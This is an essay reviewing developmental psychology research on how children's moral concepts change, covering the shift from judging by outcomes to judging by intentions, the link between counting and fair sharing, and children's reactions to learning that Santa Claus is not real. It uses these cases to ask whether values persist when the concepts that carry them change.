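Concepts such as life and mind describe the world, so a child can revise them and still care about the same things. Her concept of wrongdoing is different because it is part of what she values. If she changes her mind about what makes an action wrong, she may have learned more about something she always cared about, or she may have started to care about something else.

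### Piaget's story pairs

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked which character was naughtier. In one pair, a boy accidentally breaks fifteen cups when he opens a door, and another boy accidentally breaks one cup while misbehaving. In a similar pair, one child makes a large ink stain by accident and another makes a tiny one on purpose.

Younger children tended to choose the character who did more damage, while older children tended to choose the one with worse intentions. Psychologists call this the outcome-to-intent shift. Later summaries of Piaget's work give different ages for the shift, from about seven to ten.

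Piaget thought this shift happens because children's idea of morality itself changes. Young children think stealing is wrong because their father says so. To them, the clearest sign of wrongdoing is punishment, which usually follows damage. As children learn to cooperate with their peers, they come to see right and wrong as standards people agree on, and start to judge others by what they were trying to do.

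The story pairs are a crude test of this because they vary the damage and the intention together. A child who chooses John may think that intentions matter but that fifteen cups matter more. According to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, researchers who made the questions easier found that even three-year-olds could take intentions into account, but they still found a shift with age.

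### Naughtiness and punishment

Children's shift from judging outcomes to judging intentions might reflect a change in their moral concepts, or only better memory, self-control and understanding of minds. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Carey and colleagues (2013) tried to find out which by testing 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston.

Each child heard two stories. In one version, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but accidentally breaks his mother's mirror. In the other, a boy tries to break the mirror, but the ball lands in the box. The experimenter checked that the child knew what the boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether he should be punished and whether he was bad and naughty.

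Across both stories, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points between ages four and eight. Judgements of failed attempts changed less. For the first story children heard, which Cushman and colleagues consider the better measure, about 70% of children at every age condemned the attempt.

Children also gave different answers to the two questions. These are their first answers to the first story, with all ages combined:

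| Story | Naughty | Deserves punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental harm | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt to harm | 77% | 56% |

Judgements of naughtiness depended more on what the boy wanted, and judgements of punishment more on what happened. The two gaps in the table add up to 40 points. Cushman and colleagues calculated this total for each age and found no gap at four, 26 points at five and 46 points at eight.

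This resembles the way children come to distinguish weight from density. Four-year-olds seem to have one concept of badness that covers both what is wrong and what deserves punishment, and older children separate the two. Better memory or self-control wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, because both questions require the child to remember the same intention. The evidence about four-year-olds is weaker than the rest because 28% of their answers were excluded for failed comprehension checks, although including them made little difference.

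Cushman and colleagues propose that children first acquire a new concept of wrongness, based on intentions, which then limits what they are willing to punish. When asked about punishment first, 52% of children would punish the boy who caused an accident, compared with 30% when asked about naughtiness first. Answering the punishment question first had little effect on judgements of naughtiness. Four-year-olds did not show this pattern, as one would expect if they did not yet have the new concept. But each child took part only once, so the study can't show that individual children changed their view of naughtiness before their view of punishment.

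Adults still judge partly by outcomes. Suppose two nannies each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a hot car. One baby dies, and the other survives because the car's vents happen to be open. Experiments in *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) suggest that adults would consider the two actions about equally wrong but punish the nanny whose baby died much more. *Means to an end* notes that adults also judge more by outcomes when they are under mental load. Like the students who hesitated over whether air is matter, they seem to have added a new way of thinking to an old one. An eight-year-old who excuses an accident may therefore still feel the younger child's urge to punish it.

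### The accidental transgressor

Some of the shift could come from a better understanding of other people's beliefs. In *The accidental transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) told children aged three to eight about a boy who helps his teacher clear the tables and throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside.

In *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, Ochoa, Rodini and Moses report that children who did not understand the boy's false belief were more likely to say that he meant badly and should get into trouble. Most five-year-olds knew what he believed but still rated his intentions as neutral. Children generally did not say that he meant well until they were seven or eight.

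Killen and colleagues never stated the boy's intention, so the younger children may not have assumed he would have kept the cupcake if he had known about it. Ochoa and colleagues made the intention explicit in an experiment with 109 four- and five-year-olds and 42 adults. In one story, a character finds a kitten in a box and decides to give it to a friend to make him happy. While the character is away, the kitten leaves and a skunk gets in. In another, the character means to upset the friend with a skunk but ends up giving him a kitten.

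Children who understood the mistake usually recognised whether the character was trying to be nice or mean. But they did no better than chance when deciding whether he should get a time-out, a treat or nothing. Understanding beliefs seems to help children judge someone's intentions well before it affects whom they would punish.

When the children who misunderstood the mistake explained their choice of punishment or reward, they mentioned what the character wanted or believed more often than they mentioned the outcome, but 58% of those explanations contradicted the story. Some said that a character who meant well had been mean, apparently because they thought he knew about the skunk. These children may already have believed that people who mean harm deserve punishment, and applied that principle to a mistaken view of the facts.

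Correcting such a mistake can change a child's verdict. In *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents*, five-year-olds judged an apparently deliberate wrong more leniently when the culprit gave a good reason, such as having thought that an object was hers. This suggests that they already excused honest mistakes and only needed to hear that one had happened.

### How the question affects the answer

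Two studies, by Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) and Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001), seemed to show that young children judge almost entirely by outcomes. In one of their stories, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but unknowingly gives him a puppy. The experimenters asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Someone who strongly disapproves of Kevin could reasonably say yes, because there is nothing wrong with giving a friend a puppy.

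In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording on children's and adults' moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) repeated these studies with 138 British children and 31 adults. They asked the original question about two stories and a question such as "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?" about two others. The table, calculated from their results, shows the percentage of answers that followed the outcome rather than the intention.

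| Age | Question about the act | Question about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 97% | 46% |
| 5–6 | 95% | 29% |
| 7–8 | 95% | 16% |
| Adults | 98% | 12% |

The original question was a poor test, because even adults, who understand intentions, appeared to ignore them when answering it. Nobes and colleagues list Killen's study among those that asked about the act rather than the person, so its results may make children seem more focused on outcomes than they are. But Piaget and Cushman asked about the person, and both found a shift. The right-hand column also shows a shift, though even the youngest children considered intentions about as often as outcomes.

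Judgements about punishment are harder to explain by the wording of the question. Even after the question about the person, the outcome determined 45% of these judgements among the youngest children, 30% among seven- and eight-year-olds and 19% among adults. Some participants may have been predicting what parents would do, since parents can see a broken cup but not what the child intended. When Nobes and colleagues asked what should happen if the parents knew what the child had been trying to do, the youngest children switched to an answer based on intention 72% of the time. Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that this question may simply have reminded the children of the intention.

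They also report a result that conflicts with Cushman's account. In another experiment, participants paid more attention to intentions when they were asked about punishment first. If judging naughtiness restrains the urge to punish, asking about punishment first should have had the opposite effect.

In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt (2017) again asked children about the person, and restated that person's intention just before the children judged. In a second experiment, they added that the person had been careful. Even four- and five-year-olds now judged mainly by intention in both experiments, and with the added information, children's judgements about punishment resembled adults' from the age of five or six. Younger participants still gave outcomes more weight than older ones.

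The information about care matters because a child may think John should have opened the door more gently. Adults blame people for carelessness too, so a child who condemns John for this reason applies the adult standard but takes a harsher view of what he did. Cushman and colleagues offer a different explanation for some of the earlier evidence. In one story, a careless girl drops a puppy she is holding with one hand, while a careful girl loses hold of it because it jumps. Children may blame the careful girl less because the puppy caused its own fall.

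A more lifelike test also suggests that young children can judge by intentions. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, children watched puppets act out attempts to help or hinder. Four-year-olds judged the puppets by their intentions even when the outcomes conflicted with those intentions. Three-year-olds did so only after the hindering puppet had tried three times instead of once.

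These experiments suggest that the shift is real, but earlier and smaller than Piaget thought. It may also take longer to affect what children do. *Cognitive and affective processes in children's third-party punishment* (Arini, 2025) found that when children could actually punish someone, intentions began to affect their decisions at about age seven.

### Stage theory and domain theory

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, developed Piaget's account into a longer series of stages. Children at an early stage identify wrongdoing with bad acts, damage and punishment, while those at a later stage think being good means helping other people and earning their approval. Kohlberg assigned children to stages by the reasons they gave, so two children who both said that hitting was wrong could be at different stages.

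In this theory, each new way of thinking replaces the one before. A child might therefore say at both four and eight that hurting people is wrong, but mean at four that it gets her into trouble and at eight that a good person doesn't do it. This would be replacement even though the rule stayed the same, and it would contradict the second premise of the argument from childhood.

Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana proposed a different account, domain theory, in which children think about morality separately from social convention from an early age. Researchers test this by asking children whether an action would still be wrong without a rule against it. A child who understands the difference will say that hitting would still be wrong, but that eating with one's fingers would be fine. Cushman and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which Smetana found that three-year-olds made this distinction, and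 Heiphetz (2014) reports in a review that both children and adults make it.

If domain theory is right, children care about harm before they shift from judging outcomes to judging intentions, and this concern does not depend on obedience. Later learning can change what a child counts as harm or whom she holds responsible without giving her a new reason to care. Her early value could persist and extend to cases she didn't understand before. Some of it might also be unaffected by changes in her concepts, if she has always responded to the victim's tears.

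The findings about three-year-olds are good evidence against the idea that early morality is only obedience. They are weaker evidence that children keep the same moral standard as they get older. A child who thinks nobody should ever cause damage, even by accident, has a standard that doesn't depend on rules, but most eight-year-olds have a different one.

Moral judgement does not seem to develop steadily either. Smetana (2012) found that preschoolers with a more advanced theory of mind at first came to see moral wrongs as less independent of rules, and only later as more independent. They also thought wrongdoers deserved less punishment. This dip might be a sign of relearning, but it could also mean that children who understand minds better start to think of exceptions before they can explain them.

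Cushman's results do not fully fit either theory. Adults still judge partly by outcomes, so judging by intentions does not completely replace the earlier tendency. But if children acquire a new concept of wrongness at around five or six, they do more than apply an unchanged standard to new facts.

### The same child at four and eight

Suppose that at four a girl condemns John for breaking the cups by accident, and at eight she excuses him. One possibility is that only her beliefs about what John did have changed. At four, she thought he broke the cups on purpose or carelessly. She already believed that people deserve blame for malice or carelessness, and would have excused him if she had understood what happened.

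Alternatively, she may have known at four that it was an accident and condemned him anyway because the cups were broken. In that case, her standard of blame has changed. De Blanc's translation between models cannot describe this change, because she would be rating an event she already understood differently than before.

A researcher can tell a change of belief from a change of standard by describing the event in terms the girl understands at both ages and checking that she remembers the description. If she knows at four that John was careful and didn't want to break anything, and still condemns him, her later change of mind is a change of standard. Cushman's experimenters checked that children knew what the boy wanted, but didn't tell them that he was careful. Nobes and colleagues provided both kinds of information in their second experiment in 2017, and most of the youngest children's judgements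 then followed the intention. A change of belief therefore probably explains much of the shift, and a change of standard may explain some of the rest, especially in judgements about punishment.

There may also be no definite answer for some children. If the girl at four uses "naughty" to cover doing wrong, causing damage and deserving punishment, she has not yet chosen which matters most. Her later standard would then make her earlier one more precise rather than preserving or replacing it. At eight, she might call her earlier verdict a mistake, but she would be judging the old standard by the one she ended up with, which is the problem with hindsight that Stuart Armstrong warns about.

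Adults don't all arrive at the same standard either. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to intentions varies with their culture, their relationship to the wrongdoer and the kind of wrong. Some laws impose penalties whatever the person intended. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that children tended to consider intentions when a member of their own group did wrong, but focused more on outcomes when an outsider did. A child who fails to excuse someone may therefore understand intentions perfectly well but not take them into account when judging that person.

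Given this variation, children probably learn part of their standard from the people around them. Upbringing may also matter in other ways. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, teenagers living in institutions were less willing than others to excuse accidents, and those with a weaker theory of mind tended to judge accidents more harshly. This may be because they had less moral guidance or fewer chances to learn how other people think, but the study can't separate these explanations.

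Even if the girl's standard of blame did change, she may have cared about the same things throughout. At four, she was upset that the cups were broken and that their owner was sad. At eight, she can still be upset about both while thinking John did nothing wrong. If she blames people mainly to prevent harm, then when she starts excusing accidents she has changed her view of how to prevent it but kept the underlying value. But if she thought at four that anyone who causes damage deserves to suffer for it, and no longer thinks so at eight, she has given up a value. Psychologists have mostly asked children whom they would blame or punish, so it is unclear how often each of these happens.

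## Number concepts and equal sharing

Young children usually think a fair share is the same amount as everyone else's. An adult can check that two shares are equal by counting, but young children can recite number words for a year or more without knowing what most of them mean. If the value children place on equal sharing depends on their concept of number, it should change when they learn how counting works.

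Carey distinguishes this change from those in children's concepts of weight and matter. New number concepts let children think things they could not think before, but the old ways of representing quantity still make sense from the new point of view and keep working into adulthood. A value that relied on the old ways could therefore survive, although learning about numbers might make its meaning more exact.

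### How number words acquire meaning

The Give-N task, which Karen Wynn introduced in 1990, tests what a toddler who can count to five understands about those numbers. Parents sometimes say that such a toddler "knows" them, as Sarnecka and Wright (2011) note in *The Exact-Numbers Idea*. Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2021), in *Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, used a version in which an experimenter first asks the child to put one toy duck in a pond. The experimenter then asks for one more duck than before if the child was right, or one fewer if the child was wrong. The test ends when the child has succeeded twice with one number and failed twice with the next, or has given six ducks twice.

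Carey reports that American middle-class children can recite the count list and go through the motions of counting shortly after they turn two. They need another year and a half to two years to learn how counting represents number. At first, a child is a one-knower. She gives one duck when asked for one, but treats "two" and "six" alike, as if both meant "some". Seven to nine months later she becomes a two-knower, and then she learns "three" and "four". Psychologists call children at all these stages subset-knowers.

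At around three and a half, a child stops learning number words one at a time and can count out five or six ducks when asked. She has grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

Carey's explanation starts with two systems that infants have. One keeps track of individual objects but can handle only three or four at once. The other estimates larger amounts but can't distinguish 10 from 11. Neither can represent exactly seven. Carey proposes that a child first links "one" to a mental model of a single thing and "two" to a model of a pair, and uses each word for any set that matches its model object for object. Meanwhile, the rest of the count list is a memorised string of placeholders. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. In the bootstrapping step, she guesses that this holds for every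 number word she knows.

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel proposed in 1978 that principles, including the cardinal principle, guide children's counting from early on. If so, subset-knowers might fail Give-N only because the task is demanding. Le Corre and colleagues cite evidence against this in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (2006). Many children who correctly counted five to seven objects could not then say how many there were. Others repeated the last number, apparently only because they had learned that adults expect this answer. Carey adds that a two-knower on one task is also a two-knower on tasks with quite different demands.

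Another objection is that passing Give-N may require less conceptual change than Carey thinks. Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks when they learn to count*, cite findings that young children do not realise that swapping one object in a set for another leaves the set the same size, or that adding an object changes its size. They think learning to count and learning what numbers are may be separate processes that happen at about the same time. A child who passes Give-N might therefore have learned a procedure without yet having a general concept of number.

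### Sharing without counting

A child can share things equally without counting them. Suppose a three-year-old has eight sweets for two dolls, Anna and Bea. She gives one to Anna, one to Bea, another to Anna, and so on until she has none left. She only has to remember whose turn it is. Each doll ends up with four sweets, even if the child doesn't know what "four" means.

*Preschoolers' Counting and Sharing* (Pepper and Hunting, 1998) describes an earlier study by Pepper in which 93% of preschoolers divided 12 crackers equally between two dolls. Most dealt the crackers out one at a time, and their success was unrelated to how well they could count. About half of those who made equal shares gave no sign of knowing that the shares were equal, though some may have been unable to explain it.

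Counting skill did matter when a third doll arrived and the children had to divide the crackers again. A child who thinks in numbers can work out that the first two dolls should each give up two of their six crackers, but one who can only deal crackers out has to collect them all and start again, which may not occur to her.

In Frydman and Bryant's 1988 experiments, children shared correctly but did not infer the number of items in the second pile from the number in the first. In the example with the sweets, such a child might count Anna's four sweets and still not know how many Bea has. Frydman and Bryant argued that anyone who fully understood how sharing affects quantities would make the inference. They suggested that three-year-olds who deal may be repeating a routine they learned from others.

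*The mathematics of sharing* (2015) reports a better result, with most of the four- and five-year-olds who shared blocks correctly also making the right inference. Some of the blocks in that study were double blocks, which make the task harder, as a similar problem with sweets shows. Suppose four of the eight sweets are loose and the other four come in two pairs. If the child deals out the pieces in turn and Anna happens to get both pairs, she ends up with five sweets and Bea with three, even though each doll has had three turns. A child who thinks of fairness as taking turns could be satisfied with this, but one who cares about the number of sweets would give Bea two single sweets for each of Anna's pairs.

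Children who can deal out items don't necessarily do so unprompted. Pepper and Hunting cite a study by Davis and Hunting in which children in an informal situation, with no adult present, did not share at all.

### A preference for equal shares before counting

Babies seem to expect equal shares long before they can count. *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) summarises research finding that children in their second year expect equal outcomes when someone hands out resources to two people, and unequal outcomes when the two have made unequal efforts. This research includes *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants* (Schmidt and Sommerville, 2011), which tested infants' reactions to equal and unequal distributions.

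Experience may contribute to these expectations. *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?* discusses a finding that 12- to 15-month-olds with older siblings looked longer at a 3:1 split than at a 2:2 split. These infants may have learned to care how much each person gets, or they may have become better at comparing amounts. Looking times can also be interpreted in other ways, as the research on false beliefs has shown.

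Toddlers' sharing behaviour is more direct evidence. In *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference*, Chinese two-year-olds divided resources equally between two friends more often than chance would predict, but not between themselves and a friend. Three-year-olds favoured equal splits in both situations. On Carey's timetable, most two-year-olds are subset-knowers at best, so a preference for equal shares probably does not require the cardinal principle.

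### Counting and equal shares

Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap*, tested whether children share more equally once they understand counting. In their first experiment, 73 children aged two and a half to five and a half divided toy dinosaurs between two puppets however they chose, with four dinosaurs in one trial and six in the other. In the second, 92 children of similar ages divided stickers between themselves and a puppet who was "very sad". All the children then did the Give-N task.

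The children made equal splits in 68% of the trials with dinosaurs and 56% of those with stickers. In the dinosaur experiment, the odds of an equal split were about three times as high for children who understood the cardinal principle as for subset-knowers of the same age and sex, though this result was only just significant. With stickers the odds were nearly five times as high, and the evidence was stronger. Once the analysis took counting into account, age no longer predicted equal sharing in either experiment.

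Children who did not share the stickers equally gave away more than half about as often as they kept more than half. Chernyak and colleagues conclude that these children were not simply selfish and may have tried to be fair but failed. However, children who dropped each sticker into a box at random would have shown the same balance.

Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2019), in *Explaining early moral hypocrisy*, provide better evidence that children value equality even if they can't count. In one experiment, the children only had to say how someone ought to share. According to the researchers' article for Motherly, *Why your preschooler isn't sharing*, two- to five-year-olds saw a selfish and an equal way to share sweets, and pointed to the one they thought was right. Most chose the equal split, and their counting skills made no difference. In the other experiment, children who had divided stickers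 unequally still tended to say they had given the same to each.

In a later study of 316 children, *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers*, Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2022) report that a five-minute counting activity made children's sharing more equal than a control activity did. Children normally take more than a year to learn the cardinal principle, so the activity probably prompted them to use skills they already had. It may also have drawn their attention to how many stickers each person was getting.

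These findings are puzzling if children can share equally just by dealing. Pepper's results may differ from those of Chernyak and colleagues because adults asked the children in Pepper's study for equal shares, while Chernyak and colleagues let children decide for themselves. Chernyak's subset-knowers may have been able to deal but not thought of it, or not known that dealing makes shares equal. They may also have been younger than Pepper's preschoolers. In *Pragmatic impacts on children's understanding of exact equality*, three- to five-year-olds with better number skills understood exact equality better, and presenting the task as a sharing game did not help those with weaker skills.

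Sohail and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that poor counters can't share equally. They tested 85 children aged three to five on two tasks, giving each child 10 stickers per task. In one, the children could share the stickers with a sad puppet, and in the other, a puppet needed five of them to finish a puzzle. Counting skill predicted how close children came to giving five stickers in the sharing task but not in the puzzle task. Only 34% of the children gave exactly five in the sharing task, and counting skill did not significantly predict which children did.

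The order of the tasks mattered as well. Among children who did the puzzle first, each step up in counting level brought the split about half a sticker closer to equality. Among those who shared first, poor counters shared about as evenly as good ones. Sohail and colleagues suggest that the puzzle may have distracted poor counters from number. They did not predict this result, so another study would have to confirm it.

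### Knowing what is fair and doing it

Counting ability can explain only part of the gap between what children say about sharing and what they do. Smith, Blake and Harris found that children aged three to eight said they should share equally and expected others to share equally with them, but did not do so themselves until they were seven or eight. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that children in industrialised cultures typically pass the Give-N task by age four. Most five- and six-year-olds therefore have the number skills to share a few stickers equally, even though they don't yet do it.

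When Smith and colleagues asked three- to six-year-olds to predict what they would do, the children correctly said that they would favour themselves. This suggests that they didn't set out to be fair and then give in to temptation, or lose track of how much they were keeping. The sad puppet in Chernyak's study may have made children more generous, which would make the effect of counting easier to see. Selfishness probably matters more when children have a stronger motive to keep things.

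Blake and colleagues (2015) studied how 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven societies responded to unequal shares. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies objected to getting less than a peer. Children objected to getting more in only three of the societies, and at a later age. A child who objects only to getting less may just dislike losing out, so refusing an advantage is better evidence that she values equality for its own sake. Counting lets a child detect both kinds of inequality equally well, so it can't easily explain why the second objection appeared in fewer societies. The preference for equality found in laboratories in a few countries may also not be universal when the child has to give something up.

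### Rewarding the harder worker

Most of the evidence so far concerns equal sharing, but people also think that someone who does more work deserves a larger reward. Learning to count might lead children to replace one idea of fairness with the other. This is hard to study in industrialised countries because children's age and counting ability are closely linked there. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues therefore worked with the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane' children learn to count in the same order as American children, but later and at more varied ages.

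The researchers recruited 70 children aged 3 to 12 from six communities. After a version of Give-N, each participant heard about two children who had gone to pick bananas. One had worked hard and picked many, and the other had not worked hard and picked only a few. Pictures showed 18 bananas beside the first child and 4 beside the second. The participant then divided four or ten paper cookies between the two children.

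Nine participants could not say who had worked harder, and another five gave that child fewer cookies. The researchers left out both groups. The other 56 gave these results:

| Participants | Equal split | More for the harder worker |
|---|---|---|
| Could not count, four cookies | 8 | 9 |
| Could not count, ten cookies | 11 | 5 |
| Could count, four cookies | 3 | 9 |
| Could count, ten cookies | 3 | 8 |

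Overall, 74% of the children who could count gave more to the harder worker, compared with 42% of those who couldn't. The difference was statistically significant when the children divided ten cookies but not when they divided four. Neither age nor years of schooling predicted how they divided the cookies. One passage in the paper swaps the equal and unequal totals for the children who couldn't count, but the individual results support the paper's table.

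Even the children who could count did not reward the two workers in proportion to what they had picked. A proportional split would have given the harder worker about eight of the ten cookies, and nobody gave eight. Of the 11 counters who divided ten cookies, five gave the harder worker seven, two gave six and one gave all ten. Most of those who favoured the harder worker seem to have compromised between sharing equally and rewarding work.

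Counting may also not be the cause, since some other factor could affect both counting and sharing, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge. Boni and colleagues considered whether schooling was such a factor, because Tsimane' children might learn mathematics mainly at school and might also learn there to expect rewards for effort. Years of schooling did not explain the results, but a study of 56 children could easily miss a modest effect, and years at school are a crude measure of what a child has learned there.

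### A better tool or a different value

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues favour the view that counting gives children a better tool for rewarding effort. To do this, a child has to decide that the harder worker deserves more, work out how many extra cookies to give, and hand out the right number. A child who can't count may manage only the first step and fall back on equal shares because she knows how to make them. Jara-Ettinger told MIT News that understanding how sets change helps children decide "exactly how much more" someone deserves.

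Many of the non-counters with four cookies gave three to one worker and one to the other, which a child can do without counting. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children prefer exact rules they can justify. That might explain why other non-counters divided the cookies equally, but the experiment did not test it.

Evidence from younger children makes it unlikely that counting creates the idea that people who do more work deserve more. *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others* (Kanngiesser and Warneken, 2012) found that three- and five-year-olds considered how much work they and a partner had done when they shared a reward. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* reports that three-year-olds wanted to give more to a character who finished a task than to one who lost interest and stopped. Some three-year-olds already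 understand the cardinal principle, but the infants who expected unequal rewards after unequal effort did not.

Children's views about what people deserve also keep changing after they learn to count. In Chernyak (2023), *The emergence of young children's tolerance for inequality*, 81 children aged four to eight heard about pairs of characters who had baked 10 cookies together. They judged whether it was OK to divide the cookies in various ways, from five each to all ten for one character. When both characters had worked equally, children of all ages were less likely to approve of more unequal splits. When one had done "a lot of the work" and the other "a little bit", the younger children still mostly disapproved of very unequal splits, but the older ones often accepted them.

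The older children took less notice than the younger ones of how unequal the split was, although both characters had helped to make the cookies. If better number skills only helped children apply the idea of desert more accurately, the older children should have taken more notice. Many of the younger children could presumably count too, so learning to count is unlikely to explain the change. Chernyak suggests that children may learn explanations for inequality before they learn to question them, and that American culture may encourage this. The increasing weight children give to desert therefore looks like a partial change in what they value. It can't be a full replacement, because the older children still preferred equal shares for equal work.

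Baumard, Mascaro and Chevallier came close to testing whether children who can't count lack only a tool for applying a value they already hold. According to Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, their experiment made it impossible for three-year-olds to divide a reward equally, for example by offering one big cookie and one small one. The children tended to give more to the character who had contributed more. This shows that they recognised merit, but not that they would have chosen it over equality. Researchers could test this by letting Tsimane' children who can't count point to one of two ready-made splits, either five cookies each or seven and three. If they chose the unequal split as often as children who can count, counting would probably be only a tool. If they still preferred equal shares, the two groups would seem to differ in what they consider fair.

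Children seem to keep valuing equal sharing as their number concepts change, but the value may become more exact. A child who can't count may be content with shares of 10 and 11 grapes because she can't tell them apart. Once she learns to count, she may object to the extra grape. It is hard to say whether she always wanted exactly equal shares, or only wanted shares that looked the same and later adopted a stricter standard.

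Researchers could give the problem with the sweets that come in pairs to the same children before and after they learn the cardinal principle. If a child who used to give the dolls equal turns began, unprompted, to give them equal numbers of sweets, her concern for equality would probably have persisted and extended to a case she couldn't have recognised before. The researchers would need to know what she had heard at home, though. Sohail and colleagues cite evidence that parents often mention numbers when they teach children to share, so the same conversation could teach a child both how to count and what is fair.

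## What happens to feelings when a believed-in being turns out not to exist

A girl who loves Santa Claus and then learns that her parents buy the presents discovers that someone she loved does not exist. Learning to count is different, because the sweets a child shares are still there afterwards. The girl's case fits de Blanc's definition of an ontological crisis almost literally, because her new picture of the world no longer contains something she cared about.

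Losing belief in Santa changes a child's concepts very little. She still understands what Santa was supposed to be, so she knows exactly what is missing, whereas a child whose concept of life is changing does not. Losing Santa is therefore a good test of whether a feeling can outlast belief in its object, but it reveals little about whether the feeling can survive a change in how the child conceives of that object.

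### Children who stop believing in Santa

Young children do believe in Santa. In Australian research for *The child's pantheon* (2020), nearly 41% of the children who answered questions about him said they had seen him in real life. Presents and family rituals also give children indirect evidence that he exists. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Kids Learn the Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen* cites a late-1970s study from a Texan university town, in which 85% of four-year-olds believed in Santa, compared with 65% of six-year-olds and 25% of eight-year-olds.

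For *Encounter with reality* (1994), Carl Anderson and Norman Prentice, psychologists at the University of Texas at Austin, interviewed 52 children who no longer believed in Santa Claus. The children had typically found out at about seven. According to The New Republic's *Surprising Academic Data on What Happens When Kids Learn the Truth*, 54% had worked it out alone and another 33% had been told by their parents. The rest had worked out part of it and then asked their parents. Most had given up the belief gradually, and 79% remembered having doubts beforehand.

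The children described mostly positive reactions. Some had felt sad, disappointed or angry, but these feelings were generally mild and brief. Their parents seem to have minded more, since 40% said the discovery made them sad and only 6% said it made them happy. After learning the truth, 58% of the children pretended to believe for a while to avoid disappointing their parents. If such a child kept writing letters to Santa, an observer might have thought she was still devoted to him, when consideration for her parents had replaced that devotion.

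Candice Mills, Thalia Goldstein and colleagues asked similar questions thirty years later in *Debunking the Santa myth* (2024). They interviewed 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 44 of their parents, and surveyed 383 adults about their own childhoods. Both the children and the surveyed adults had stopped believing at around eight on average, though the age varied a lot.

About a third of the children and half of the adults reported some negative emotion, according to the paper's abstract. In a New Zealand Herald article, Mills and Goldstein put the figure at roughly half for both groups, and Prospect's *The Santa Claus delusion* (2024) gives 45.8% for the children. The figures may differ because they count different feelings. The McGill article reports that a third of the children had felt sad and one in six had felt angry. Nearly 45% of the children had felt happy or proud, but only about 20%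 of the adults remembered feeling good.

The bad feelings were usually short-lived. Parents said the feelings lasted no more than a day for 25% of the children, and between a week and a month in a few cases. About 6% of the adults (some 23 people) remembered feeling bad for more than a year. In both groups, people whose parents had done more to promote Santa were more likely to have felt bad. Adults who remembered only negative feelings tended to have found out at an older age, and were more likely to have learned the truth suddenly and from someone else.

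Some of this distress had causes other than losing Santa. One adult had felt "very betrayed" by parents who taught their children not to lie but had been lying to them for years. That anger depends on valuing honesty and has little to do with Santa. Another participant remembered being devastated that "there really was no magic anywhere", which is closer to an ontological crisis because the participant had stopped believing in a whole category of things.

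The vast majority of the children and adults said they did or would celebrate Santa with their own children, including some who had felt bad when they discovered he wasn't real. But the custom doesn't require everyone to believe in Santa, since the parents who run it don't. A child's enjoyment of presents and family traditions doesn't depend on believing in him either, and the discovery can bring new pleasures. One child was proud to be "trusted enough to keep a secret" from younger siblings. The continued custom is therefore weak evidence that anyone's affection for Santa himself survived. To test that, researchers would have to ask children how fond of him they are before and after they stop believing.

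### The trouble with remembered feelings

All of these children and adults were describing the past. The children in the 2024 study had learned the truth within the previous three years, but the adults were 18 to 76 years old, so the oldest were recalling events from more than sixty years earlier.

*Unringing the bell*, an article about false memories, describes Piaget's childhood memory of his nanny fighting off an attacker who tried to kidnap him. As an adult he learned that the nanny had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack vividly. A person can evidently remember an event clearly even though it never happened, and a remembered feeling could be just as unreliable.

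Memory may explain why the adults reported more distress and less happiness than the children. Adults could have forgotten a mild reaction and remembered a strong one, or picked up the common idea that learning the truth about Santa is sad. But the children may also have played down their feelings to an interviewer, and some of the adults grew up when families handled the matter differently. Parents' reports are not a reliable check either, because children in Anderson and Prentice's study reported far more positive and negative feelings than their parents did. The parents in the later study may therefore have missed some of their children's distress.

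### Companions that children know are pretend

Many children have strong feelings about imaginary companions, such as invisible friends or invented animals, that they have never believed were real. Children sometimes get angry with their companions or complain that the companions disobey them. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008) argue that most children understand very well that their companions are pretend, even though the anger and complaints can make it look as if they have confused fantasy with reality. Their evidence includes remarks that children made in interviews without being asked whether the companion was real.

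*A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson, 1993) compared 12 four-year-olds who had imaginary companions with 15 who did not. The two groups were equally good at distinguishing fantasy from reality. About seven months later, the children's descriptions of their companions had changed no more than their descriptions of real friends. The study was small, and a stable description is not the same as a stable attachment, but the companions were clearly more than passing inventions.

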